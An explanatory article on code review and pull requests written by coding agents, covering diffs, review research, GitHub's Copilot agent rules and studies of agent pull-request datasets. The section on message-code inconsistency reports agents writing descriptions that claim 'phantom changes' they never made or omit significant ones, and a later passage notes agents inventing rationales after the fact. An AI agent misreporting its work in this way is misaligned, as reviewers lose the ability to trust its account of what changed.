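# Pull requests written by coding agents and how people review them

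## Diffs, pull requests and code review

A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a codebase, the source files from which a team builds its software. It includes a description, a line-by-line record of the changes and a place for discussion. Many teams require code review, in which someone other than the author reads the pull request before the changes are merged. People used to write all pull requests, but coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision, now write many of them. Reviewers receive these in the same form as a colleague's.

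### Reading a diff

The record of changes is a diff: the lines added and removed between two versions of a codebase. Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer whose basket comes to exactly 50 has to pay for shipping anyway. A developer finds the cause and fixes it. In the common "unified" format, the diff looks like this:

```
--- old/shipping.py
+++ new/shipping.py
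@@ -8,7 +8,7 @@
 FLAT_RATE = 4.95
 
 def shipping_cost(order):
-    # free above 50
-    if order.total() > 50:
+    # free from 50 upwards
+    if order.total() >= 50:
         return 0
     return FLAT_RATE
```

The first two lines name the file before and after the edit. The line with the @ signs shows that the passage starts at line 8 and runs for seven lines in both the old and new versions. GNU's manual for the diff program calls such a passage a hunk.

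Lines that begin with a space are context, which appears in both versions and helps the reader find her place. The first ones here set a flat rate of 4.95 and open a function that calculates an order's shipping cost. The change removes the two lines that begin with a minus sign, which are a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) and a check for whether the order's total is greater than 50. The two lines that begin with a plus sign replace them, and the new check is for "greater than or equal to 50". The last two lines, also context, make shipping free if the check succeeds and charge the flat rate otherwise.

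The repair is one character, an equals sign, but the diff shows one line removed and one added because diff compares files line by line. GNU's *An Example of Unified Format* shows the same effect with two versions of the opening of the Tao Te Ching. "The Named" becomes "The named", and the diff removes one line and adds another to change a single capital letter. The shipping fix therefore counts as two lines added and two removed, in one file, and half of those four lines are comments.

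### From edit to merge

The developer keeps the shop's code in Git, the most widely used version control system, which stores the project's files and their history. To make a change, she starts a branch, a line of development separate from the shared version, edits the code there and records the edit as a commit.

A commit is a snapshot of the whole project at one moment. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes, so software has to compute every diff by comparing two snapshots. The result depends on which two it compares. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that the same two branches can produce different diffs on two of the site's pages if the shared branch has gained commits since the other branch split from it.

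Next she uploads the branch to GitHub, a site that hosts Git projects, and opens a pull request to propose merging it into the main branch. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page's tabs for the conversation, commits, automated checks and changed files. In the changed files tab, reviewers read the diff and attach comments to particular lines. To show unfinished work, she could open the request as a draft, which nobody can merge.

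Opening the request sets off continuous integration, or CI. Martin Fowler, a software consultant who has written about the practice since 2001, defines it in *Continuous Integration* (2024) as a habit of the whole team: everyone merges into the shared codebase at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies each merge. In everyday use the name has shrunk to the second half, the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. The shop's CI service builds the program with the fix in it, runs the tests and reports that all of them pass. (They passed when the bug went in, too. No test tried an order of exactly 50.)

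A colleague reads the diff, perhaps asks for a test of the 50-euro case, and approves. Many projects enforce this order with branch protection rules. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that these rules keep the merge button disabled until the request meets the project's conditions, commonly that one reviewer has approved it and every required check has passed.

Then she merges. Git works out what has changed on each branch since they split and applies both sets of changes together. If two people have rewritten the same line in different ways, the changes conflict and a person has to decide between them. Otherwise Git merges them automatically. The fix is then part of the main branch.

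If a merged pull request causes trouble later, the team can revert it. Git's revert command records new commits that reverse the effect of the old ones, which stay in the history. On GitHub, the revert is itself a pull request that somebody has to merge, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains.

### From inspection meetings to lightweight review

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before these tools existed, though the process was far more laborious. Michael Fagan formalized code review at IBM, setting out a procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). He later traced the idea to his early career in hardware, where an error in a chip meant scrapping it and manufacturing the batch again. He estimated that fixing a software error early costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as fixing it late.

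A Fagan inspection needed about four people with fixed roles: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They heard an overview, studied the material alone and then met. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud and covered every piece of logic at least once, while the others used checklists to look for errors. The meeting was only for finding errors, so the moderator noted any obvious solution but the group was not supposed to look for one. Sessions lasted at most two hours because people found fewer errors after that. The coder then fixed the errors, and the moderator checked that every point was settled.

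Fagan reported good results. In a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, for example, inspections caught 82 percent of all the errors recorded up to six months after release. He also reported that the whole process took 90 to 100 people-hours for systems programming, which covered roughly a thousand lines at the hourly rates he lists.

Few organisations could keep this up for every change, and getting everyone into a room caused delays. In one 1990s study, 20 percent of an inspection's duration was lost to scheduling. Researchers at Bellcore, the American telephone companies' laboratory, had by then built a tool called ICICLE to shorten inspections. Open-source projects such as the Apache web server held frequent reviews of small changes by email. By the early 2010s, Microsoft, Google and Facebook each had a web or desktop tool in which reviewers commented on a diff whenever they had time.

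*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) gave the new practice its usual name, modern code review, and defined it as informal, tool-based and regular. It has since become less informal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) notes that many teams now have checklists, a required number of approvals and a deadline for the reviewer. Review is also quick, with a median time from submission to acceptance of under four hours at Google and under 24 hours across eight large open-source projects, according to figures cited in the same paper.

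The material under review changed along with the procedure. Fagan's team worked through a module with the design documents at hand, and one stage of the process taught them what the module was for. A modern reviewer usually gets only the diff and whatever description the author wrote, and has to find any other context herself.

### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird studied what people expect from this lighter kind of review and whether they get it. They watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review real changes and interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

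Finding defects came first: 44 percent of the programmers named it as their main reason for reviewing. Improving the code came close behind, at 39 percent. By this they meant making working code more readable or consistent, or deleting parts that nothing uses. Another 17 percent put better solutions to the same problem first. (With the purposes below, which 6 to 9 percent each put first, the shares add up to more than 100, so some people evidently gave more than one first reason.)

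The remaining purposes concern the team more than the code. The author learns from the comments, and the reviewer learns a part of the system that someone else wrote. Colleagues hear about a change before it lands. Review also spreads responsibility, so that no part of the codebase depends on one person. One manager spoke of grooming "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Few respondents ranked any of these purposes first, but all but one of the interviewees brought up learning unprompted. Other companies seem to want much the same. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (Dorner et al., 2023) compared five studies of what industry expects from review, and those expectations include knowledge sharing and shared ownership as well as finding defects.

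The comments did not match the survey answers. Code improvements made up 29 percent of them and defects only 14 percent, which put defects fourth among nine categories. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case. Out of 570 comments, six raised a high-level defect and five a security problem. Reviewers therefore mostly discussed things other than defects, even though finding defects was the main official purpose of review. The share of defects that they missed is unknown, because nobody knew how many the changes contained.

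Some of these purposes may be shifting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at a large software company where AI tools are everywhere. Of the 322 developers who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71 percent agreed that it had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. But 62 percent said that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and half said that they learned fewer new coding approaches from them. Opinion was split, 43 percent to 38, on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. These are impressions from a single company, though they fit the obvious guess that there is less to teach when the author did not write the code.

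### Understanding the change

Few comments concerned defects, even though everyone said they wanted reviews to find them. Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers struggled to understand the changes. Interviewees raised this problem without being asked about it, and one senior developer said the hardest part of a review was working out why the author had made the change. Questions and answers about what a change did, or why, were the second most common kind of comment.

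The survey supports this reading. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving code. A reviewer can spot a badly named variable in a file she has never seen, but she has to know what a condition is for to notice that it is wrong. Of those surveyed, 91 percent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed.

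The study covers one company in 2012, and its authors concede that understanding may be less of a problem where projects are small or everybody knows the whole system. But later work supports its finding. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) found that comprehension was the main challenge reported across the studies it collected. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had ten developers think aloud through 34 reviews, and found that they established the context and rationale of a change before analysing any of its code. The reviewers needed this understanding to decide whether to approve, comment or look further.

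A diff shows exactly what text changed, but not what the program will now do. That depends on the changed lines together with all the unchanged lines, most of which are in other files, so reviewers need to look beyond the diff.

Even a change as simple as the shipping fix raises questions that its diff doesn't answer. The function `order.total()` is defined somewhere else. If it adds up prices before discounts, a customer with a 55-euro basket and a 10-euro voucher pays 45 euros and still gets free shipping, which the shop may not intend. The basket page may also have its own copy of the old rule, in which case customers with exactly 50 euros would still see that they must pay for shipping. To find out, the reviewer has to open other files, run the program or ask the author. The Microsoft reviewers did all of these, and in 20 to 40 percent of cases they talked to someone in person.

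Running the tests helps, but only with the cases that somebody thought to test. In one example Fowler describes, he had added a feature that called an existing function, while a colleague had moved some of that function's logic into the code that called it. The colleague had correctly updated every call that existed at the time. Someone who reviewed either diff alone would have found nothing wrong with it, and Git merged the two without reporting a conflict because the changes did not overlap in the text. A test then failed because Fowler's new call lacked the logic that had been moved out of the function.

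## How a coding agent hands back its work and who counts as its author

Suppose the shop's developer gives the free-shipping bug to a coding agent instead of fixing it herself. Her colleague still receives a pull request with a description and a diff. But the project's tests may not have run yet, the rules on who may approve the change are different, and the author is less obvious.

GitHub's own agent is a good example because it does most of its work on the site where that work is reviewed. Its full name is Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, but most people call it Copilot.

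### From task to draft

The shop keeps a list of issues, each describing a bug or a requested feature, and the developer assigns this one to Copilot as she would to a colleague. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says the agent can also be started by a chat message, a security alert, a comment on an existing pull request, or an automation. Automations run on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, so nobody asks for the particular change.

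Copilot works on a copy of the code in an environment that GitHub creates for the session and destroys afterwards. There it can search the code, edit files, and run tests and linters (programs that check code for style and common mistakes). According to GitHub's *Application card*, a firewall blocks connections to unauthorised hosts by default to keep the company's code from leaking. Copilot also scans its new code for security flaws, exposed passwords and risky dependencies, and tries to fix any it finds.

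Limits on these sessions affect what a reviewer receives. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Copilot can change only one repository per run, works on one branch at a time and opens one pull request for each task. If a change affects both the shop's website and a warehouse system in another repository, it arrives as at least two requests, so no single diff shows the whole change.

Copilot uploads its commits to a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. Each commit lists the developer who assigned the task as a co-author, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Since April 2026 Copilot has also signed its commits. Before then, projects that required signed commits could not use the agent. The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026),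 but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the code.

According to GitHub, when Copilot starts from an issue, it opens a draft pull request shortly afterwards, so there may be little to review at first. After its first run, Copilot updates the description with the changes it made and may add a note about resources it could not reach.

Until 31 March 2026, working with GitHub's Copilot agent always meant opening a pull request. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that Copilot can instead work on a branch, where the developer reads the diff, asks for any further changes, and creates a pull request once she is satisfied. This is now the default for sessions on GitHub's website, though she can still ask for a pull request straight away in her prompt. Failed attempts used to leave a rejected or abandoned pull request behind, but some can now disappear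 before anyone else sees them. For anyone counting merges, Copilot's pull requests from before and after that date are therefore not quite comparable.

### Tests, comments and approval

A colleague's pull request normally starts the project's CI workflows, the scripts that build and test the project on GitHub, at once. When Copilot opens the pull request, by default they wait until a person clicks a button to let them run. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that workflows can have access to secrets, which a change to the workflow files could misuse. The reviewer is therefore supposed to check the code for anything dangerous before she has the project's own test results. Copilot may already have run the same tests in its temporary environment, but then she has only the agent's record that they passed. Projects can turn off this approval requirement.

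A reviewer can request changes by mentioning @copilot in a comment. Copilot adds an eyes emoji to the comment to acknowledge it, then updates the code. It responds only to people with write access to the repository, so strangers cannot direct it on a public project. The reviewer can also push her own commits to the branch.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a paper about a large dataset of agents' pull requests, reproduces an exchange between Copilot and a human reviewer. Copilot took on an issue, wrote a patch and submitted it with a detailed description. The reviewer commented on it, and Copilot changed the code in a new commit and replied. The paper notes that some of the agents could not yet respond to review comments.

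GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but Copilot opens its requests from its own account. Under that rule alone, the developer who assigned the task could approve the result, and the change would reach customers without a second person having seen it. GitHub therefore doesn't count that developer's approval towards the number the project requires. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says that the developer cannot approve the request at all. It also says that Copilot's requests always start as drafts and need human approval before anyone merges them, whereas GitHub says that a second reviewer has to approve if the repository requires approvals.

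The reviewer also gets a record of how the change was made, which colleagues rarely supply. A link on the pull request's timeline opens the session log, which she can watch live while Copilot works. GitHub contrasts this with AI assistants in a code editor, where decisions made during a session are lost unless someone commits them.

### Which account opens the request

These rules apply to Copilot, and requests from other agents need not follow them. Agents also differ in which account opens the request. Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin have their own bot accounts. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the code editor Cursor use the account of the developer who started them. Newer data in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) show that Google's agent Jules also has a bot account and that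 some Cursor requests come from a bot.

If the shop's developer uses Codex, GitHub treats her as the author. She cannot approve her own pull request, so if the project requires an approval, it has to come from somebody else. CI starts as it would for any other pull request of hers. Her colleague sees her name at the top and may not realise that an agent wrote the code unless the branch name or description shows it.

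A bot account makes it clear that an agent did the work, but it can be hard to find out who asked for it. Russo calls this person the launcher and looked for one behind nearly 12,000 agent pull requests from 2025, using records such as the assignee, the author of the issue and the co-authors of commits. Russo found a launcher for 80 percent of them. Almost all the rest were Devin's. Russo found no launcher for 81 percent of Devin's pull requests, compared with 0.1 percent or less for every other agent.

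Most of the people Russo identified as launching agent pull requests already had ties to the project. Owners or members of the repository launched 44 percent of all the agent pull requests, collaborators or earlier contributors launched 32 percent, and people with no formal association launched only 4 percent.

The account that opened a pull request can hide whether the work came from inside the project. Farrag collected review comments on agents' pull requests and checked whether the account that opened each request belonged to an owner, member or collaborator. It did for 51 percent of the comments on Cursor's requests, 43 percent for Claude Code and 38 percent for Codex, but only 7 percent for Devin and 1 percent for Copilot. Judging by the account alone, a reader would therefore take Copilot for an outside contributor in almost every case.

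Bot accounts also complicate billing for Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer. GitHub needs a licensed account to attribute each review to, and there is none when a bot opens a pull request and the review starts automatically. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the product did not cover these cases until August 2026, when GitHub began to bill the organisation directly.

### What counts as agent-authored

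Accounts are a poor guide to authorship, so it makes more sense to call a pull request agent-authored when a coding agent wrote most of its code, whichever account opened it. A fix that Codex wrote and a developer submitted under her own name is therefore agent-authored.

"Mainly" is harder to define when people and agents share the work. Suppose Copilot changes the shop's `>` to `>=`, and a colleague then pushes forty lines of tests to the same branch. The colleague wrote nearly all of the lines in the request, but the agent wrote the only part customers will notice, so one could reasonably call either the main author.

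The commit history helps show who wrote the code because it records which account made each commit. The list of co-authors doesn't help, since Copilot adds the developer's name whether or not she wrote any of the code. In large datasets, each pull request has a single label based on its account, branch name or description. The label stays the same however many commits people add, so a request labeled as an agent's may include code that people wrote. A request labeled as human may also contain a good deal of agent-written code, because a developer can ask Copilot for changes to a request she opened herself.

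A third case leaves nothing to label. The developer has an agent edit the files on her own computer, reads the result, and commits it under her own name on a branch called `shipping-fix`. By the definition this is agent-authored, but on GitHub it looks just like code she typed herself. (If she had typed most of it and accepted a few suggestions from an autocomplete tool, it would be hers.)

Studies that compare agents with people may count undeclared agent work as human. Russo describes the label "human" as an inference by exclusion, and Farrag notes that the human group strictly consists of pull requests without detected agent markers. If this group includes a lot of undeclared agent work, the two groups will probably look more alike than they are. The problem gets worse as more developers use agents, so it should affect comparisons from 2026 more than those from early 2025.

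Whoever counts as the author, GitHub's application card makes the user responsible for reviewing and validating what Copilot produces.

### How AIDev finds agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agent-authored pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled at Queen's University in Canada. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the first version. They searched public GitHub projects for marks that five agents leave, up to 22 June 2025. The last column of the table counts pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Stars are bookmarks from GitHub users, which researchers use as a rough measure of a project's popularity.

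| Agent | What the search looked for | Requests found | In projects with 500 or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` | 411,621 | 2,686 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24,893 | 2,729 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, and Copilot's account | 16,531 | 1,462 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` | 1,981 | 144 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 | 101 |
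| Total | | 456,535 | 7,122 |

Codex accounts for 90 percent of the pull requests, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks before the search ended. Merge rates differ between agents, so the rate for the whole dataset mostly reflects Codex. It also mostly reflects obscure projects. Fewer than one in a hundred Codex requests went to a project with 500 or more stars, compared with about one in nine of Devin's. Codex and Devin have almost equal shares of the requests to these popular projects.

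Claude Code makes up only 0.3 percent of the total, probably more because of how Li and colleagues searched than because few people used the tool. They looked for its "Co-Authored-By" line in the text of pull requests, but Claude Code normally puts that line in commit messages. In pull request descriptions it adds a different line, "Generated with Claude Code", which Farrag searched for in a later study. Developers can delete either line. The 101 requests from popular projects are very little evidence about one of the main coding agents.

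The searches can also pick up pull requests that no agent wrote. For example, a person fixing a blinking text cursor might name a branch `cursor/blink`. Li and colleagues confirmed the account name as well as the branch for Copilot, but for Cursor they relied on the branch name and a start date of 1 January 2025.

The current release is twice as large, with 932,791 requests from 116,211 repositories. Its cutoff is 1 August 2025, less than six weeks after the first version's. For most requests it includes only basic facts, such as the title, description, dates and whether someone merged them. Reviews, comments and diffs are available only for a curated subset of 33,596 requests, less than 4 percent of the total, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

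Pull requests are unevenly distributed in the curated subset too. Russo found that 404 of its repositories, about one in seven, received 83 percent of them. A result that seems to describe thousands of projects can therefore mostly reflect a few hundred busy ones.

The subset's requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and its last recorded merge or closure came less than four hours after the last request was opened, so any request merged in August is still listed as open. This lowers a merge rate that counts all requests, though probably not by much, since fewer than 5 percent of the requests in Russo's 404 repositories were still open.

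The age of the data matters more. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 security-related requests from the curated subset. That paper and Russo's both date from 2026 but describe what agents did in the first seven months of 2025. Russo returned to GitHub in June 2026, but only for human pull requests opened during the original period. The companies behind these agents have replaced the underlying models several times since that period.

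Farrag's dataset covers pull requests created from December 2024 to the end of September 2026 in about 4,100 repositories, and contains 92,042 review comments on agent requests that met the study's criteria. It adds Jules as a sixth agent and uses more marks to identify agent requests, including `claude/` branches and links to Codex tasks in descriptions.

Farrag chose the repositories from AIDev, so projects that first tried agents after July 2025 are missing. The study also included only pull requests on which someone had started a discussion of a particular line, so it is useful for learning what reviewers write to agents, but not how often they write nothing.

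### Anthropic's replacement for pull requests

These datasets cover public projects on GitHub and exclude the private repositories where companies do most of their work. At least one company has stopped using pull requests for its main codebase. Anthropic (2026) describes moving its monorepo, a single repository that many teams share, from Git to its own version control system, Scion. It also built a review tool, Antique, that uses its own change requests instead of pull requests.

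*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart Anthropic published of its daily merges. In the chart, Antique change requests first appear in late May 2026, outnumber pull requests by mid-June and have almost completely replaced them by mid-July.

Anthropic made the change because its agent, Claude, was producing more code than the old tools could handle. The company reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure seems to be a peak, not an average. Willison describes the chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the May average. However, merge counts don't measure useful work, and they would also rise if agents split the same work into smaller changes.

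Git struggled at this scale mainly because of how much data it had to copy. Anthropic's CI checks out the code about 25 million times a day, and a compressed working copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes. If every checkout fetched all of it, the traffic would exceed 600 petabytes a day. Scion does more of the work on central servers, so each machine needs less local data. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) explains that, as a result, people can no longer work independently offline, as they can with Git. One of Scion's engineers said that this hardly mattered, because Claude is by far its heaviest user and is always online.

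Central systems for huge codebases existed before Anthropic built Scion. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, an engineer on Databricks' source control team, points readers to complaints that Scion closely follows Mononoke, which Facebook built. Anthropic needed such a system largely to keep up with code that Claude had written, which is a more recent reason. Seven people, using Claude, built Scion and completed the migration in five months.

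People cannot read 30,000 changes a day as carefully as the reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study did, and Anthropic does not expect them to. Its Claude Code team, for example, aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

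## What the diff and its description leave out

A reviewer of an agent's change needs to know what changed, why, what else the change affects and which other solutions the agent rejected. For the shop's shipping fix, the diff shows only what changed. The reviewer learns of the shop's promise to its customers only if somebody mentioned it in the description or the linked issue. The diff also doesn't show whether the basket page needs the same fix, or whether the agent first tried `> 49.99`, which is equivalent when prices are in whole cents, and rejected it because it makes the rule harder to read.

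| What a reviewer needs | In the diff | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Yes, line by line | Usually, as a summary |
| Why | Sometimes, in a code comment | If the author explains it, as most guides recommend |
| What else it affects | Only within the lines shown | Only if the author volunteers it |
| What the author rejected | No | Only if the author volunteers it |

### What descriptions contain

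*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) lists eight elements recommended across 22 guides to writing descriptions: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, links to related issues, a description of the tests, the kind of feedback the author wants, the order in which to read the files, and screenshots. The list does not include effects on untouched code or rejected alternatives, so an author can follow all of this advice without mentioning either.

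The researchers then examined about 80,000 pull requests from a 2019 archive, which predates coding agents. About 55 percent explained the code, about as many stated a purpose, and 45 percent linked to an issue. The researchers couldn't determine how many gave a reason. They used a language model to find these elements, and it was right only 30 percent of the time when it reported a reason, so they dropped that element from the analysis. Yet a reason was among the elements that the 57 developers they surveyed valued most consistently.

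Agents have recognisable styles. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, measured the descriptions in AIDev's curated subset. Codex was the only agent to make heavy use of headings and lists. Claude Code and Copilot wrote at length, Claude Code with many emojis and Copilot with many blocks of code. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and was the most polite. (The study counts headings per 1,000 characters, so a long description needs more of them to score the same.)

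Copilot's pull requests drew the most comments from reviewers, Claude Code's the longest and most positive ones, and Cursor's the most negative. Watanabe and colleagues also associate structured descriptions with quicker reviews, but that link depends heavily on Codex. Its requests took a median of 0.02 hours, little more than a minute, from opening to merge or closure, which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff. Many of the developers who submitted Codex's work had presumably looked at the code beforehand. The time people took to write a first comment differed very little between agents.

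None of this shows whether the descriptions supply the information reviewers lack. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers were often unsure why an agent had made a design choice or whether it had tested enough.

### When the description does not match the code

A description can also be wrong about what changed. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such mismatches in 23,247 closed requests from AIDev. They gave each request a score between 0 and 1:

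score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part checks whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The file-type part checks whether files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. The task part checks whether the description's wording fits the kind of work. Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand and used them to set a cutoff of 0.61, and requests that scored below it counted as badly mismatched.

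There were 406 of these, or 1.7 percent. More than half came from Copilot:

| Agent | Closed requests | Badly mismatched | Merge rate, mismatched | Merge rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
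| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The researchers sorted 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches into eight types. In 45 percent, the description mentioned changes that the agent had not made, which they call phantom changes. Another 22 percent left out significant changes, and 19 percent had placeholder or boilerplate text.

Much of the gap in merge rates between pull requests with bad descriptions (28 percent) and the rest (80 percent) comes from Copilot. Without Copilot's requests, the rates are 62 percent and about 82 percent, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20. Copilot opens its drafts early, so a failed session can leave a description of planned changes and no code, and nobody merges an empty draft, however accurate its description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it",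 which suggests that they saw many such drafts. After they controlled for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, bad descriptions were still associated with less merging, though the association was smaller. An observational study can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

The 1.7 percent figure is uncertain and covers only gross mismatches. On the hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the requests the score flagged were false alarms, and the score missed 45 percent of the real mismatches. The score also cannot check statements about behaviour. If an agent described the shipping fix correctly but left `>` in the code and edited only the comment, the description would still have a suitable length, the right file type and the vocabulary of a bug fix.

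Two other studies found agents and people about equally accurate at describing their changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how closely descriptions resembled their diffs in wording and meaning, and agents scored slightly higher than people. It included only merged requests, which excludes most of the bad mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found small differences in both directions. Agents' commit messages were closer to the code, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, while people's pull request descriptions were closer to the commit messages they summarised, at 0.88 against 0.86.

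Similarity to the diff is also a questionable goal, because a description scores well by repeating what the reviewer can already see in the diff. A sentence about the shop's promise to its customers would help her more, but it could easily lower the score because nothing in the code resembles it.

### Reasons and rejected alternatives

*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) calls code a "lossy record of intent". A developer may give an agent an incomplete request, notice that it misunderstood, add constraints and reject a design before she gets what she wants, but the final diff contains only the version she accepted.

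*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case. An agent is reworking how a system resends messages after a failed delivery. The engineer tells it not to retry after a fixed delay, because if the receiving system goes down, all the senders would try again at once as it recovers and could overwhelm it. The agent switches to delays that grow with each failure and vary at random. Someone who reads the merged diff sees an elaborate timing rule and might reasonably propose simplifying it to a fixed delay. In the paper's design, software saves the session and links it to the commit, so that readers can still find the engineer's objection.

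It matters that the record dates from the time of the decision, because an agent that explains its choice a week later may give a plausible reason that did not influence it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes preserving the rejected options from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

People also lose track of the reasoning behind their own code. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes returning to his own tool for freeing disk space on CI machines. He found it hard to review other people's changes because "too much of that reasoning lived only in my head", and he had to reconstruct it to judge their side effects. One option in the tool deletes the swap file, disk space that a computer uses when memory runs short. Without that file, a build can fail in ways that look unrelated, and one user took a couple of days to trace a failure to this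 option. A diff that turned the option on by default could be a single word long. Lumbroso now keeps written records of such decisions, including the alternatives he rejected, and asks contributors to explain theirs.

Tool makers have similar ideas. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a survey of proposals for changing or replacing the pull request, found nine documents that describe saved session records and eight that describe keeping the discussion in threads with the agent. Reviewers can already get some of this from Copilot's session log, but they still have to find the decision that matters.

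### Code outside the change

Effects on the rest of the system are harder to write down, because the author may not know about them either. Suppose the shop wants its confirmation email to say when an order will arrive, which is always the next working day. An agent submits this:

```
--- old/emails.py
+++ new/emails.py
@@ -1,2 +1,11 @@
+from datetime import timedelta
+
+def next_working_day(day):
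+    day += timedelta(days=1)
+    while day.weekday() >= 5:
+        day += timedelta(days=1)
+    return day
+
 def confirmation(order):
-    return f"Thank you for order {order.number}."
+    return (f"Thank you for order {order.number}. "
+            f"It arrives on {next_working_day(order.date)}.")
```

The new helper function moves to the next day and keeps advancing while that day is a Saturday or Sunday, which Python numbers 5 and 6. A Friday order arrives on Monday, and the agent's test confirms it. The code is correct and the description is accurate.

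But the shop's warehouse software already uses a function that does this, `next_delivery_day` in `delivery.py`. The agent never opened that file, so it isn't in the diff. The reviewer will notice the duplicate only if she remembers the older function or looks for it, and a search for the new function's name won't find the old one.

Nothing goes wrong until the shop starts delivering on Saturdays. A developer then updates `next_delivery_day`, and her diff also looks complete, but the email still promises Monday to customers whose parcels come on Saturday.

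Reviewers catch some of these. One reviewer's entire comment on an agent's pull request was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file the agent had not touched. To measure how often reviewers point to existing code like this, Farrag wrote a program that picks out the names of files, functions and other items in a comment and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the change. Of the comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5 percent named something outside the change.

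Some of those matches could be accidental. A reviewer might mention a function from a well-known library, and the repository might happen to contain one with the same name. Larger repositories contain more names, so accidental matches should become more common with size and could create the pattern Farrag was looking for. Farrag therefore used two negative controls, in which any match has to be a coincidence. In the first, the program looked up the same names in an unrelated repository of similar size, and only 1.1 percent of the comments matched. The second used five randomly chosen repositories of similar size and in the same language, and 1.4 percent matched.

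For every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository, the share of comments that name outside code rose by 2.46 percentage points. Accidental matches, estimated from the controls, account for 0.57 points of that. The remaining rise is 1.89 points, or 1.11 after adjusting for the agent, the month and the reviewer's standing in the project. Most of the rise is between small repositories and those with a few thousand code files. In larger repositories, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the share keeps rising.

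Comments on people's pull requests follow much the same pattern. In Farrag's main comparison, the odds of comments naming code outside the diff rose slightly faster with size for agents' pull requests than for people's, by a ratio of 1.15. When Farrag compared pull requests from the same repository and month, the ratio fell to 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.22, so the difference is not robust.

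The true share of such comments is probably higher than 6.5 percent. In a check of 600 comments, about 80 percent of the program's matches were right, but it found only 44 percent of the actual references. More importantly, the study counts only what reviewers noticed. If nobody remembers `next_delivery_day`, nobody comments on it. Similar rates for agents and people therefore don't show that both reuse code equally well.

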